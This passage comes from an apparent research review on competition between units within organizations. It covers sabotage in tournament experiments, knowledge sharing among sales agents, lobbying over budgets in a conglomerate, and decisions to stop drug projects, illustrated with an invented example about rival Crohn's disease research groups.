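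Much of the lost output was work that students never did. Only 60% of those whose rivals' judgments affected their pay said they had expected an accurate count, compared with almost 90% of all participants. Once Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for this expectation, output was no longer lower in these groups. However, students answered the question at the end of the session, so some may have blamed their rivals for their own poor performance.

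These results weaken the argument that a rival unit in the same organization makes a good critic, because a rival that gains by finding flaws also gains by exaggerating them. A unit that expects exaggerated criticism may put less work into its data. Headquarters can reduce the problem by letting the rival raise objections but leaving the decision to an outside evaluator.

Even with a neutral judge, the prize was an expensive way to get more work. Each group of eight produced about 9.4 extra adjusted envelopes, which cost $25 for the prize and $9.40 in ordinary pay. Each extra envelope therefore cost about $3.70, compared with the usual $1.

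### Rivalry and the reluctance to ask

People may keep useful knowledge to themselves to protect an advantage, or because nobody has asked them for it. In *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020) tried to separate these explanations at a company that sells television, phone and internet services to people who call in. Its computer system assigned calls to agents at random, but an agent at the 75th percentile brought in about 48% more revenue per call than one at the 25th. Many agents attributed such differences to knowledge, like when to suggest a product or how to answer an objection.

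For four weeks, Sandvik and colleagues paired each of 653 agents with a random partner and published the pairs' joint results. They divided the agents into four groups at random, keeping those with the same manager together:

- One group received no further instructions and served as a control.
- Agents in the meetings group filled in a worksheet about their recent calls, asked their partners for advice and wrote it down. Pairs who handed in their worksheets could talk again over a free lunch.
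- Pairs in the prize group competed for rewards worth about $50, such as golf vouchers. Each week the organizers compared three pairs, and the one whose sales had improved most won.
- The fourth group had both the meetings and the prizes.

The worksheets addressed the awkwardness of asking for help, and the prizes gave partners a reason to offer it. Revenue per call rose by 24% in the meetings group and 13% in the prize group. Adding prizes to the meetings helped little further. Twenty weeks after the experiment, agents who had held meetings, with or without prizes, were still selling 18% to 21% more than the control groups, while the prize group's advantage had disappeared. This pattern suggests that agents learned something from the meetings, while the prizes made them work harder for a while. The published version of *Workplace Knowledge Flows* gives a more cautious figure for the meetings,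 a gain of more than 15%.

Other details suggest that partners exchanged knowledge. Between 72% and 82% of the worksheets contained specific sales advice, and the agents with such worksheets had the largest lasting gains. Weak sellers benefited most from strong partners. The strong sellers' results held steady, so helping doesn't seem to have hurt their sales much. One agent said that an "intimidation factor" had kept her from approaching colleagues before.

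Reluctance to ask was therefore a bigger obstacle than rivalry in this firm, but the rivalry was mild. Although commission rates depended partly on agents' relative rank, helping one colleague rarely moved an agent into a lower pay band, and when it did, take-home pay fell by less than 10%. Agents also lost no calls by teaching a colleague a better sales pitch. The immunology group could lose much more by sharing its blood marker.

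The experiment suggests an inexpensive first step for headquarters. Before changing how it rewards two research units, it could pair members of one unit with members of the other and give them a worksheet about recent failed experiments. If the units start sharing useful results, the obstacle was that nobody had been asking for them. If people attend but reveal little, rivalry is the more likely obstacle.

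### Competition between groups

Individuals competed in both tournament experiments, while in the sales firm pairs competed against other pairs for prizes. Agents who held meetings and competed for prizes did about as well as those who only held meetings, so a modest contest between pairs did not noticeably discourage sharing within them. The experiment was less suited to showing whether pairs withheld advice from their competitors, because agents did not know which pairs those were until a random draw at the end of the week.

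Soccer provides evidence on larger groups with more at stake. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta studied a rule change that increased the reward for winning, and compared it with another competition in which the same teams played for unchanged rewards. According to Harbring and Irlenbusch, measures of attacking play, such as shots on goal, tended to rise, but so did measures of obstruction, such as yellow cards. Carpenter and colleagues add that there was no net change in scoring. The pattern resembles the laboratory results, even though a referee could punish fouls. A research unit that holds back a failed experiment is less likely to be caught than a player who commits a foul.

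### The order of projects on the agenda

Stein's argument for letting projects compete depends on headquarters being able to tell which ones are better. Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues (2021), in *The Sequence Effect in Panel Decisions*, found that a project's place on the agenda can affect how much money it gets. They studied a panel of five directors who allocated research money at a multinational professional services firm. The requests were fairly small; one was for £48,000 to develop software that would predict how glass behaves in an explosion.

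The analysis covers 588 decisions over 16 meeting days between 2006 and 2008. The panel's secretary grouped the applications by field, such as acoustics or bridges. Within each field, she sorted them by the applicant's surname or application number, in ascending or descending order, or put them in a random order. Neither the applicants nor the panel knew which method she had used. The order was not always fully random, but statistical tests found no sign that she had arranged the applications by quality or importance.

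Among applications that received money, those that came directly after a funded project got a 23% smaller share of what they had requested. Towards the end of a meeting, the reduction was 55%. The evidence that the order affected whether an application received any money was weaker, significant only at the 10% level. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Better Ways to Green-Light New Projects* therefore overstates the result when it claims that funding one project makes it unlikely that the next will be funded. The panel gave at least some money to 71% of the applications.

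A shrinking budget does not seem to explain the effect. The firm often had trouble spending all its research money, and the result held when Criscuolo and colleagues adjusted for the amount left after each decision. The effect also faded after two decisions, whereas a budget shortage would affect every later project. Criscuolo and colleagues think that panel members who had just approved a good project did not expect another one, somewhat like gamblers who expect tails because the last toss was heads. They attribute the larger effect late in meetings to fatigue, which they did not measure.

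Three of the five directors were each responsible for one of the firm's main practice areas and argued for its projects, so the panel included advocates for competing areas. Even when the director presenting a project knew more about its field than the others did, the reduction after a funded project was 36%, though this result is also only weakly significant.

If a research board has just approved an antibody project, a pill considered next might get less money for reasons unrelated to its data. Units that knew this would have a reason to lobby for a better place on the agenda. Criscuolo and colleagues suggest that each panel member assess every project independently before the meeting, in a different random order for each member. They could not estimate how much good research was lost because of the effect, since the firm kept little information about its projects' outcomes.

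### How research units differ from the participants

In the tournament experiments, the students worked for half an hour or two hours and competed for small sums. Research units may compete for years, and people's jobs and reputations can depend on the outcome. Higher stakes should increase both effort and sabotage, but units that expect to keep competing have a reason to avoid sabotage, because a rival can retaliate later. Cooperation broke down in the last round of the Bonn and Erfurt experiment, which suggests that a unit may show less restraint when it expects headquarters to close it.

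The students also knew exactly what they had to produce, yet more than half of their counts of each other's envelopes were wrong when their pay depended on the count. Research units often disagree about how to define success, which makes it easier to belittle a rival's work without obviously lying. The disagreement also makes honest criticism harder to tell from sabotage, since headquarters may have no one in the letter carrier's role.

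Belonging to a team could make people more or less willing to undermine a rival. A researcher who hides a result from a sibling unit shares any benefit with the rest of the team, which weakens the selfish motive. But hiding it may feel more acceptable when it protects colleagues' jobs. The students stuffing envelopes had no team to protect, so their behaviour cannot show which effect is stronger.

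## Surveys and internal records from multi-unit companies

Pairing members of two rival research units, as the sales firm paired its agents, will help only if people who know each other better also share more information. In *Social Structure of “Coopetition” Within a Multiunit Organization*, Tsai (2002) studied a large company whose units both cooperated and competed, and found that whether closer contact led to more sharing depended on what the units were competing for.

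### Rivals for customers and rivals for budgets

Tsai mapped the ties between units in a network using sociometric techniques, which usually involve asking people in each unit about all the others. He examined two ways of coordinating units, formal hierarchy with centralized decisions and informal social contact. More social contact went with more knowledge sharing among units that competed for market share, but not among units that competed for internal resources.

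The difference makes sense when you work out what a unit loses by helping. Suppose two units each have 10% of a market and other companies have the remaining 80%. One unit teaches the other a technique that wins it another 3% of the market. If the new customers come from the other sellers in proportion to their size, the unit that shared the technique loses only a third of a percentage point.

Now suppose the two units split a fixed budget, and headquarters gives the second unit another $3 million because of the technique. The first unit loses $3 million. If twenty units shared the budget, each of the others would lose much less, so the temptation to withhold knowledge should be strongest when only two units compete for the same money.

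Tsai's result does not prove that resource rivals hide things from each other. Units that compete for customers usually make similar products, so each probably knows something the other can use. Units that compete only for a budget, like the Crohn's groups and the migraine team, may have nothing useful to share. More contact would then make little difference, even if they were willing to share.

The two Crohn's groups compete for the same money, and each knows things that would help the other. So whether joint seminars would help them depends on which explanation is right. This is hard to settle with surveys, because a unit that withholds a result has a reason not to admit it, and the other unit may not know the result exists.

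Some of the contact among market rivals may also have resulted from sharing rather than caused it, since people get to know each other by exchanging useful knowledge. This is less convincing as an explanation of the contrast, because it would have to apply to one kind of rival and not the other.

Centralization was associated with less knowledge sharing between units. This may be because units with little authority wait for headquarters to pass knowledge along, or because headquarters takes control where units are already failing to cooperate. Giving units more freedom might lead them to share more. It might also lead them to repeat more of each other's work, if Birkinshaw and Lingblad are right that charter overlap is more common where units make their own decisions.

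Luo, Slotegraaf and Pan (2006) link simultaneous cooperation and competition between departments to better performance, which suggests that a company doesn't have to choose between the two. But good performance may be partly a cause of the mixture, because a successful company can afford to give several departments what they want, which makes it easier for them to cooperate while they compete. Departments also tend to have different jobs, and one that loses an argument over money seldom has to disband, whereas a research team may have to if headquarters rejects its solution.

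### Where knowledge gets stuck

A unit can lack knowledge that its sibling has even when no one is keeping it secret. *Knowledge sharing in organizations* (Hansen, Mors and Lovås, 2005) examines 121 product development teams and divides knowledge sharing into three phases: deciding whether to look for knowledge in other parts of the company, searching for it, and transferring it. Ties within a team and ties to other units affected these phases differently, so a network that helps with one phase may not help with another.

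The distinction is useful for identifying hoarding. Each phase can fail for ordinary reasons or because of rivalry, as these invented examples from the Crohn's groups show:

| Phase | Ordinary failure | Failure caused by rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to ask | The pill group assumes that the antibody group knows nothing relevant | The pill group doesn't want to reveal what it is working on |
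| Searching | Nobody remembers who ran the experiment | The people who ran it keep quiet |
| Transferring | The method is hard to explain | The antibody group sends the data late or leaves some out |

A survey that measured only how much knowledge units received would lump all six failures together. Headquarters might then change how it rewards the units when they needed a better index of past experiments.

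Hansen's *The Search-Transfer Problem* covers 120 product-development projects in 41 divisions of a large electronics company. Weak ties between units helped project teams find useful knowledge elsewhere in the company but impeded its transfer, which Hansen relates to the complexity of the knowledge. A researcher with a weak tie to another group, such as a colleague there they talk to twice a year, may learn that the group has a blood marker for Crohn's disease but probably won't learn how to use it. An annual conference could therefore help units avoid repeating experiments, but people would need to work together for a while to share a difficult method.

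Other units may also leave a unit out because they think it has little to offer. *Knowledge Flows Within Multinational Corporations* describes knowledge moving mainly among capable subsidiaries (the local companies that a multinational owns), while an isolated minority rarely takes part. The isolated subsidiaries also perform worse. Isolation may have caused their poor performance, but a subsidiary that performs badly will also get fewer requests for advice. Either explanation could be true without any unit hiding knowledge from a competitor.

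A team that can't find earlier results may repeat an experiment that another unit has already done. Headquarters might respond by merging the two units, but that decision should depend on why the work was duplicated. If neither unit can find the other's results, a shared register would be cheaper than a merger and would preserve both attempts at the problem. A merger, at least of laboratories and tools, is easier to justify when the units know about each other's work and repeat it anyway.

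### Knowledge as a source of power

Sharing knowledge takes time, especially when people can explain what they know only in person. Mahnke adds in *Does Knowledge Sharing Pay* that subsidiaries compete for reputation and resources, so a manager may fear that other units will exploit what they learn. This is a plausible motive for hoarding knowledge, but it does not show that managers act on it.

Mudambi and Navarra (2004), in *Is knowledge power?*, argue that a subsidiary's bargaining power depends largely on the knowledge flowing between it and the rest of the company. Its managers can use that power for rent-seeking, which means obtaining favours at the expense of the rest of the organization, including headquarters and other subsidiaries.

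A subsidiary usually cannot leave its parent company, so its power comes from people and relationships the parent could lose. Mudambi and Navarra point out that key managers can quit, and that a subsidiary may decline to use an important relationship on the company's behalf. Similarly, if only three people can run the antibody group's best assay, headquarters will hesitate to cut that group's budget even if nobody has threatened to resign.

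Mudambi and Navarra report that data from high-technology subsidiaries in the UK strongly supported their theory that knowledge flows give a subsidiary power within the company. But power could also lead to knowledge flows, because a subsidiary that already has influence may attract more requests for its knowledge and get more money to produce it. The theory also concerns power that comes from knowledge moving around the company, not from withholding it.

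Withholding knowledge can leave a subsidiary with less influence. *The interplay of networking activities and internal knowledge actions for subsidiary influence* used data on 184 foreign-owned subsidiaries in the UK and found that strategic resources such as knowledge increased a subsidiary's influence only when the subsidiary transferred the knowledge back to headquarters.

A research unit that wants influence therefore has a reason to tell headquarters about its successes, but not to tell sibling units about them or to tell anyone about its failures. The antibody group could show its blood marker to the board, receive the credit, and still delay giving the pill group the details. In that case, a research head who hears plenty of news from every unit could wrongly conclude that the units tell each other as much.

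*How Subsidiaries Can Gain Power in Multinational Corporations*, a strategy+business magazine summary of a 2014 paper by Mudambi, Pedersen and Andersson, advises subsidiary managers to stay engaged with the company's other businesses while looking outside for new knowledge. Subsidiaries that focus only outside the company can damage their relationships with sister units and get less attention from the home office.

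### Haggling inside the company

Units also lobby over smaller things than the annual budget. Poppo (1995), in *Influence Activities and Strategic Coordination*, compared a Fortune 100 company's dealings with outside suppliers with the dealings between its own profit centres, which are units that headquarters judges by their own profits. Managers of profit centres haggled over price adjustments, and renegotiation cost more inside the company than in comparable outside markets.

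Poppo traces this behaviour to decentralization, imperfect monitoring and a system that judges managers by their relative performance. Suppose headquarters ranks two profit centres, and one sells parts to the other. If the buyer obtains a price cut of $100,000, its profit rises and the seller's falls by that amount, so the gap between them changes by $200,000. The same cut from an outside supplier would change the gap by only $100,000, even though it would save the company money and the internal cut would not.

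Research units argue over who pays for a shared laboratory or who lends staff to a joint project, though they rarely sell each other parts. If headquarters ranks them against each other, they have the same reason as units that do sell each other parts to dispute small bills at length.

Poppo also found an advantage in dealing with sister units. Profit centres disclosed more private information about their costs than outside suppliers did, and the company implemented cost reductions more effectively in its internal markets. Managers in the same company haggled more but also disclosed more, possibly because headquarters can require disclosure from a unit whose accounts it controls but can't stop the unit from arguing about the price.

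This finding is compatible with Tsai's because the comparisons differ. Units that compete for resources may be more secretive than other sibling units and still be more open than an independent company would be. A research head considering replacing an internal team with an outside contractor should therefore expect less haggling but possibly less information. However, costs are easier to disclose on demand than research results, because accounts have a standard form, while a failed experiment may be recorded only in a notebook and in the memory of the person who ran it.

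However, Poppo also found that the company's internal markets seemed to undermine the creation of unique assets, which is one of the usual reasons for making something in-house. She calls the study exploratory, and it covers only one company. But because it compares inside and outside suppliers, it is more informative than a survey that only asked managers whether their colleagues were difficult to deal with.

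### Padded budgets

The most detailed evidence on lobbying comes from the accounts of one conglomerate, a company with divisions in several industries. *Opening the Black Box* (Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner, 2010) uses the planned and actual spending of its twenty business units from 2002 to 2006, along with internal documents and interviews with managers. The company had more than 100,000 employees and plants in over fifteen countries, and 43 people served as chief executives of the units during this period.

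Budgeting took most of the year. Unit chiefs began identifying opportunities in January, negotiated with their division heads in February, and presented three-year plans to the executive board, which decided in April. Negotiations over the following year's budget began in June and ended in October or November. Units used standardized forms throughout, and a central department scheduled the meetings and checked the figures.

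Even then, a unit could spend its budget at its own discretion only on small investments, up to a limit of between 0.7% and 2.3% of its assets, depending on the division. Anything larger required a memo, a calculation of the project's value on a spreadsheet from headquarters, and the board's approval. The board also considered looser criteria, including the reputation of the unit's chief. This later stage was shorter and less formal, and Glaser and colleagues argue that it left more room for favours.

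In 83% of cases, the units invested less than they had planned. Glaser and colleagues interpret this as deliberate padding of the plans. Padding leads the company to set aside money for projects that do not happen, and it deprives headquarters of the unbiased figures it needs to coordinate the units.

Some of the gap may have come from optimism. The units also overestimated their sales, and those in three of the five divisions overestimated their profits. A manager who sincerely expects too many customers will plan too much capacity. Telling optimism from padding would require knowing what managers believed when they submitted their budgets, which accounts do not record.

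More powerful managers did not pad their budgets noticeably more than others. If all managers exaggerate by about the same amount, headquarters can still tell which units have the better prospects. Consistent with this, planned budgets were larger for units with better growth prospects and higher profitability, and Glaser and colleagues detected no effect of managers' power on them. The planning stage therefore looked more like Stein's winner-picking than like the models in which headquarters supports weak divisions.

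The forms and meetings may have kept powerful managers from distorting the plans, as Glaser and colleagues suggest. But if Milgrom and Roberts are right to count defences against lobbying as influence costs, the nearly year-long negotiations were one of those costs.

### Who received unexpected money

Glaser and colleagues tested for lobbying by studying what happened when the company received money that nobody had planned for. This avoided much of the problem with comparing managers' power with their units' total spending, which is that a manager may have become powerful by running a unit that always had a large budget. Headquarters sold eight stakes in other companies during the period. The sales took place in six quarters and brought in an average of €938 million in each. Unit managers neither controlled the stakes nor decided when to sell them.

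Glaser and colleagues built six indices to measure managers' power. The first was based on a manager's years at the company, years in senior positions, and time spent in the same unit as someone who later joined the executive board. Another was based on similarities to the company's chief executive, such as having attended the same university or speaking the same native language, and a third averaged these two. The other three were based on survey questions, such as whether managers dropped in at headquarters to say hello or had lunch with the head of their division.

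After an average windfall, units invested about 41% more than in an ordinary quarter, although this overall effect was significant only at the 10% level once Glaser and colleagues controlled for investment opportunities. On the first index, a unit whose manager was at the 25th percentile increased its investment by only 2%, while one whose manager was at the 75th increased it by 39%. For a unit that normally invested €10 million a quarter, those increases would be €200,000 and €3.9 million. The other indices gave similar or larger effects.

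The windfalls also help explain why managers would pad their budgets. Suppose a unit needs €10 million but gets approval to invest €12 million. In an ordinary quarter, it spends €10 million. When unexpected money arrives, the board becomes more willing to approve projects, and the unit can spend the remaining €2 million without going over its plan. In the company's records, actual investment moved closer to planned investment after windfalls.

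Interviews with managers supported this account. Some said that approval became easier because the company didn't want to accumulate enough cash to attract activist shareholders. They also said that money left over from a unit's regular budget was not available to other units, whereas every unit could claim a share of a windfall. The regular budget, once approved, therefore resembled the fixed part of the budget in the contest model, and the windfall resembled the part that units compete for.

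### Connections, ability and waste

Greater ability does not seem to explain why powerful managers receive more money. Glaser and colleagues found no evidence that units with powerful managers had faster sales growth, and their results held after they accounted for two rough measures of ability, degrees from elite universities and directorships at other companies. Powerful managers also did not seem to have moved into the units with the best prospects. Only eleven of the 43 managers moved from running one unit to another, and they were no more powerful than the rest.

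The survey is weaker evidence than the career records. Only 20 of the 43 managers replied, including 65% of those still at the company but only 22% of those who had left. They answered in the summer of 2008, after the company had distributed the money, so managers who had done well in the meantime might have reported closer connections. The indices based on careers and backgrounds gave similar results, which is reassuring because they do not depend on managers' own accounts.

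*Opening the black box* (2013), the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, provides evidence that powerful managers often made poor investments with the extra money they obtained. They overinvested after windfalls, and their units later had lower performance and productivity. These findings connect managers' influence to worse decisions, so they are evidence of influence costs in the full sense. Obtaining more money would not by itself show a loss to the company, since the extra investments might have been good ones.

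The study still covers only one company, though that company resembled other conglomerates in several respects. The stock market valued it at about 15% less than comparable independent businesses, close to the average discount in earlier research on American conglomerates. But its headquarters were in Europe, and Glaser and colleagues cite a survey by Graham, Harvey and Puri which found that corporate politics affects investment more in firms based outside the United States. An American company might show the same pattern less strongly.

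Glaser and colleagues suggest that companies set rules in advance for distributing unexpected money. They also suggest that their results may justify moving managers regularly between divisions. A research organization could easily adopt the first suggestion. For example, its board could decide in January how to reassign the money if a trial ends early, before any group knows whether it will benefit. Moving group leaders would be harder, because an expert on antibodies can't easily take over a migraine programme.

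### Why research budgets did not follow the pattern

The windfalls had no detectable effect on research and development spending, even in units with powerful managers. Glaser and colleagues had expected this. Companies tend to keep research spending steady and often set it as a fixed share of sales. Most of the money pays scientists and engineers, whom a unit cannot hire at short notice. Units in many conglomerates also share research centres, so a unit's chief has less control over research than over a new production line.

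The absence of an effect on research spending is weaker evidence than the positive result for investment, because data on planned research spending began only in 2004 and never covered two of the units. The records also give only each unit's total research spending, which can stay constant while groups within the unit compete over which drug gets the next trial.

The reasons for the steadiness also apply better to some research resources than to others. Headquarters can't double a team of chemists in one quarter, but it can approve a new microscope or transfer processor time from one team to another. If the pattern in the conglomerate carries over to research, lobbying should most affect resources that headquarters can reassign quickly, and should do so when more of them become available than planned.

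## Drug-project records and company reports on starting and stopping research

A steady research budget can still go to the wrong projects. The conglomerate's accounts were too coarse to show this, but drug-trial records cover individual projects. Guedj and Scharfstein's *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004) uses these records to examine whether managers with only one or two drugs keep them in development too long.

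### A rule for stopping

Guedj and Scharfstein treat the decision to pay for Phase II as a comparison of two amounts. Let p be the chance that the Phase II trial succeeds, X the value of developing the drug further if it does, I the cost of the trial, and A what the company could get for the drug if it stopped now, for example by selling the rights. The company should continue if

pX − I ≥ A

A manager who would lose something personal by stopping adds a private benefit, b, to the left side:

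pX − I + b ≥ A

Suppose that X is $200 million, A is $5 million, and I is $23.5 million, the average cost of a Phase II trial in an earlier study that Guedj and Scharfstein cite. The company should continue if p is at least 28.5/200, or 14.25%. If the manager's private benefit is worth $10 million, she will continue if p is at least 18.5/200, or 9.25%.

A drug with a 10% chance of success falls between these limits. Continuing it would return an expected $20 million, but the trial costs $23.5 million, for an expected loss of $3.5 million. Stopping would bring in $5 million, so the manager's decision to continue costs the company $8.5 million. A drug with a 30% chance would continue under either rule, so private benefits change the decision only for drugs between the limits.

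The private benefit, b, could be expertise useful only in this project or this firm. Guedj and Scharfstein add that b could also represent a manager's excessive optimism. An overly optimistic manager and one protecting her job would make the same decision, so researchers cannot distinguish them using trial records.

The manager of a drug in a large company may have the same private benefit, but the decision to continue belongs to someone more senior, who chooses among many drugs and has no reason to favour one, as in Stein's account of winner-picking. Guedj and Scharfstein therefore expected small firms to take a larger share of their drugs into Phase II than large firms, and a larger share of those drugs to fail there. They expected the pattern to be weaker in small firms that were short of cash, because investors would refuse to fund a trial they expected to lose money.

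### Cancer drugs in small and large firms

Guedj and Scharfstein collected Phase I trials of cancer drugs from abstracts published by the American Society of Clinical Oncology between 1990 and 2002. Their main analysis covers 235 drug candidates from publicly traded firms. They classified a firm as "early stage" if its annual revenue was no more than $30 million, and as "mature" otherwise. They also divided the early-stage firms by whether they had more or less than $30 million in cash.

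| | Mature firms | All early-stage firms | Early-stage, little cash | Early-stage, more cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in Phase I | 139 | 96 | 55 | 41 |
| Share that entered Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% | 50.9% | 75.6% |
| Share of those that entered Phase III within three more years | 34.9% | 13.6% | 25.0% | 3.2% |

Early-stage firms advanced more drugs into Phase II than mature firms did, but far fewer of those drugs into Phase III. The difference was largest among early-stage firms with more cash, which took 31 drugs into Phase II and only one of them into Phase III. The US Food and Drug Administration eventually approved 28.6% of the drugs from mature firms that entered Phase II within two years, compared with 8.5% of those from early-stage firms.

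The mature firms' drugs also had better medical results, though this evidence is weaker. Tumours shrank in about 12% of patients in the mature firms' Phase II trials and 6% in the early-stage firms' trials. Among trials that began within two years of Phase I, the gap was 4.4 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. It grew to 5.9 points when Guedj and Scharfstein adjusted for differences between the drugs. They could not find results for every trial, because some firms never finished their trials or never published the results.

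The pattern does not seem to reflect small firms reasonably accepting a lower chance of success for a bigger payoff. The two groups' drugs were about equally novel, and adjusting for novelty and market size barely changed the results. The early-stage firms' successful drugs also earned less, averaging $108 million in sales in their third year on the market, compared with $204 million for the mature firms' drugs. However, the sales figures cover only 24 drugs, and a large company can sell more of the same drug because it already has a sales force.

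Having an outside partner did not make small firms noticeably more selective. In 62.5% of cases, the early-stage firm had an alliance at the time of the Phase I trial, typically with a large drug company that helped pay for development in exchange for rights to the drug. Drugs developed under an alliance moved into Phase II about as often as those that small firms developed alone.

### Experience as a rival explanation

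Large firms may also do better because they have run more trials. Guedj and Scharfstein cite Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira, who found a similar difference between small and large firms and attributed it to learning by doing. An inexperienced firm could choose the wrong dose or patients and so fail to show that a good drug works.

The counts in the cancer study are consistent with this explanation. Within the time limits, 8 of the early-stage firms' 96 drugs (8.3%) reached Phase III, compared with 22 of the mature firms' 139 (15.8%). If both groups had started with equally good drugs and run equally good trials, the early-stage firms' lower standards would have added weak drugs to Phase II without removing any strong ones, and at least as large a share of their drugs should have reached Phase III. The share was only about half as large, so besides being reluctant to stop, the early-stage firms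 must have had worse drugs, run worse trials or struggled to pay for Phase III, which cost an average of $86.3 million in the earlier study.

However, inexperience doesn't easily explain why small firms with more cash had worse results than those with less. Guedj and Scharfstein's account does, because a manager with enough money can continue a weak drug without persuading anyone. Another possible explanation is that the firms with more cash had poorer drugs to begin with. Guedj and Scharfstein suggest that firms raise more cash when the stock market values biotechnology highly, and investors may fund companies with poorer drugs at such times. Only eight early-stage drugs reached Phase III in total, so a few different outcomes would also have changed this comparison considerably.

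In *A Breath of Fresh Air?* (2009), Arora, Gambardella and colleagues tried to separate a firm's choice of drugs from its ability to develop them. They analysed 3,311 projects that entered preclinical research between 1980 and 1994. Their model estimates both how promising a drug had to look before a firm tested it in people and how likely the firm's drugs were to succeed.

Established drug companies still did better than newer biotechnology firms after this adjustment, and older biotechnology firms resembled the established companies. This fits the experience explanation, although the older firms may have survived because they were better from the start. But Arora and colleagues adjusted only for the decision to begin trials in people. If newer firms continued too many weak drugs after Phase I, those failures could appear in the model as a lack of ability. Experience and reluctance to stop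 probably both contributed, but neither study shows how much each did.

### From small firms to sibling units

Guedj and Scharfstein compared whole firms and did not observe competition between units inside the mature ones. A research unit with one drug is only analogous to an early-stage firm. The unit's scientists can often move to another project, which should make stopping the drug less painful, but its leader may still lose a team and a reputation.

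The large company's advantage also depends on what headquarters knows. If the pill group believes that its Crohn's drug has a 10% chance of success but tells the research board 15%, the board may apply the stopping rule perfectly and still pay for a trial that the true estimate would have stopped. The shared rewards that Schlapp and colleagues analyze address this problem, which Guedj and Scharfstein's simple framework leaves out.

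A rival drug from a sibling unit changes the calculation for both the board and the manager. Suppose the board could spend the pill's trial money on the antibody instead and gain an extra $10 million after costs. It should then continue the pill only if p is at least 38.5/200, or 19.25%. But if stopping the pill also gives the antibody group the Crohn's charter, the pill's manager may lose more than she would without a rival. If her private benefit doubles to $20 million and she ignores the antibody's prospects, she will want to continue whenever p is above 4.25%.

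In this example, the rival drug means that headquarters has a better use for the money and the pill's manager has more to hide. A study of trial records could compare these effects if its data showed which drugs were competing with another unit's drug for the same charter, and when one unit's drug failed. The cancer study did not divide the mature firms' drugs this way.

The results for firms with more cash also suggest a danger in guaranteed research budgets. Milgrom and Roberts recommend fixing some budgets in advance to discourage lobbying, but a unit with three years of guaranteed money can continue a weak project, much as a cash-rich firm can. Headquarters could reserve a fixed amount for each unit and release it in stages, as projects meet test targets agreed on beforehand. Units would then have less reason to lobby against each other but would still need good results to continue their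 projects.

### When companies reward progress

Guedj and Scharfstein assume that senior managers have no reason to favour one drug over another. Such managers may still want to advance as many drugs as possible if the company pays them for doing so. Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025) examined this possibility in *Firm Boundaries and Incentives*, using data on 3,802 projects at 42 large drug companies between 2006 and 2020. Each project was one drug for one disease.

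The companies' own drugs had a success rate of 5.3% from Phase I to approval, compared with 13.6% for drugs licensed from other firms. After adjusting for the type of drug, the disease and the company, Da Rin and colleagues found that the companies' own drugs were still 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to succeed in Phase II, where the average success rate was about 30%.

Most of this Phase II gap occurred at companies that tied part of executives' pay to research goals, such as the number of drugs advancing to the next phase. The share of companies with such schemes rose from about 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020. Da Rin and colleagues argue that managers can most easily get away with advancing weak drugs into Phase II, because the team still knows more about the drug than anyone else and so many drugs fail in Phase II that one more failure is unlikely to attract blame. By Phase III, there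 is more evidence about the drug, and the cost of the trial leads to closer scrutiny.

A company might introduce these bonuses because its results were already poor, which would create a link between bonuses and failure even if the bonuses did no harm. To test this, Da Rin and colleagues looked at the years before and after companies introduced them. The gap in success rates between internal and licensed drugs showed no clear trend beforehand and widened afterwards, while the licensed drugs' success rate stayed about the same. The number of internal projects, for which the median was six, also rose by about one after four years and two after nine.

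This is better evidence than a simple comparison of companies with and without bonuses. But companies chose whether and when to introduce bonuses, and may have changed their research in other ways around the same time. The pay data also cover executives rather than the people running each trial, though Da Rin and colleagues expect corporate goals to influence research teams.

The licensed drugs' advantage had other causes too. Companies seem to have chosen promising drugs to license, since outside analysts gave licensed drugs better odds of approval than similar internal ones. Licensing contracts also make it harder to stop a project for business reasons. Among 377 discontinued projects with a known reason, internal projects were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely than licensed ones to have ended because the company preferred other projects. So large companies do stop some of their own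 projects in favour of others, as the argument for internal capital markets requires, but the records do not show whether they stopped the right ones.

An AstraZeneca review quoted by Da Rin and colleagues supports the suspicion that targets can push weak drugs forward. It covered 28 drugs that failed in Phase II because they did not work well enough. Five had entered the phase on weak clinical evidence, and the review suggested that annual targets for the number of advancing projects might have been responsible. Hal Barron made a similar point, "If you reward progression, you will get progression," when he was head of research at GSK.

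A Pfizer review found that some teams had too little evidence about how their drug acted in the body to interpret its failure in Phase II. They could not tell whether the drug had failed to affect its biological target or whether the target had nothing to do with the disease. This makes a failed trial less useful to other units, even if they hear about it immediately. If the immunology group knew that the target was wrong, the gastroenterology group could avoid it, but after an uninterpretable failure neither group would know whether the target was at fault.

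Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015), in *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?*, discuss "quick-kill" strategies, which move the decision to stop a project earlier in development so that fewer drugs fail late. They observe that companies accept a weak project's eventual failure as part of a risky business, and may even praise the team for persevering. A team therefore risks little by continuing a weak project and may gain nothing by being honest and stopping it early.

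Suppose a company has ten drugs ready for Phase II trials costing $23.5 million each, and seven would fail. An early test costs $2 million per drug and identifies four of the seven failures. The company would spend $20 million on tests and save $94 million on trials. But if the test also led the company to stop one of the three good drugs, and that drug was worth $200 million after Phase II, the company would lose about $100 million overall.

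A manager who objects to an early test may therefore have a sound argument as well as a private benefit. To judge the objection, headquarters needs to know how often the test rejects good drugs, which it can learn only by continuing some drugs that fail. Few managers will propose continuing a rival's failed drug, so headquarters may have to choose these drugs itself.

### A contest for unusual ideas

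Decisions to start research raise a different problem, because there are no trial results to argue about. In *Are Transformational Ideas Harder to Fund?*, Krieger and Nanda (2021) studied an internal contest at one of the largest drug companies. The company set up the contest to find "transformative, breakthrough innovation" that its usual funding process might reject. Winning teams received an average of about $2 million and 18 months away from their normal jobs to develop their ideas.

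Teams from more than 20 research offices submitted 165 applications in the round that Krieger and Nanda observed. The organizers removed those that did not fit the programme, and 146 company scientists reviewed 51 developed proposals. A committee, guided by the reviewers' scores, chose twelve teams to present their ideas by video in August 2020. A panel of eight company leaders and one outside academic selected four for funding.

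Krieger and Nanda learned most from the audience, who were mostly company scientists. They scored each project from 1 to 5 on its potential to transform research, breadth of use, feasibility, time to a first prototype, and team. The organizers told them to weight transformational potential three times as heavily as breadth or timing, and feasibility and team twice as heavily. Later, 61 participants divided an imaginary $100 among the four projects in their session, and could see their own weighted scores as they did so.

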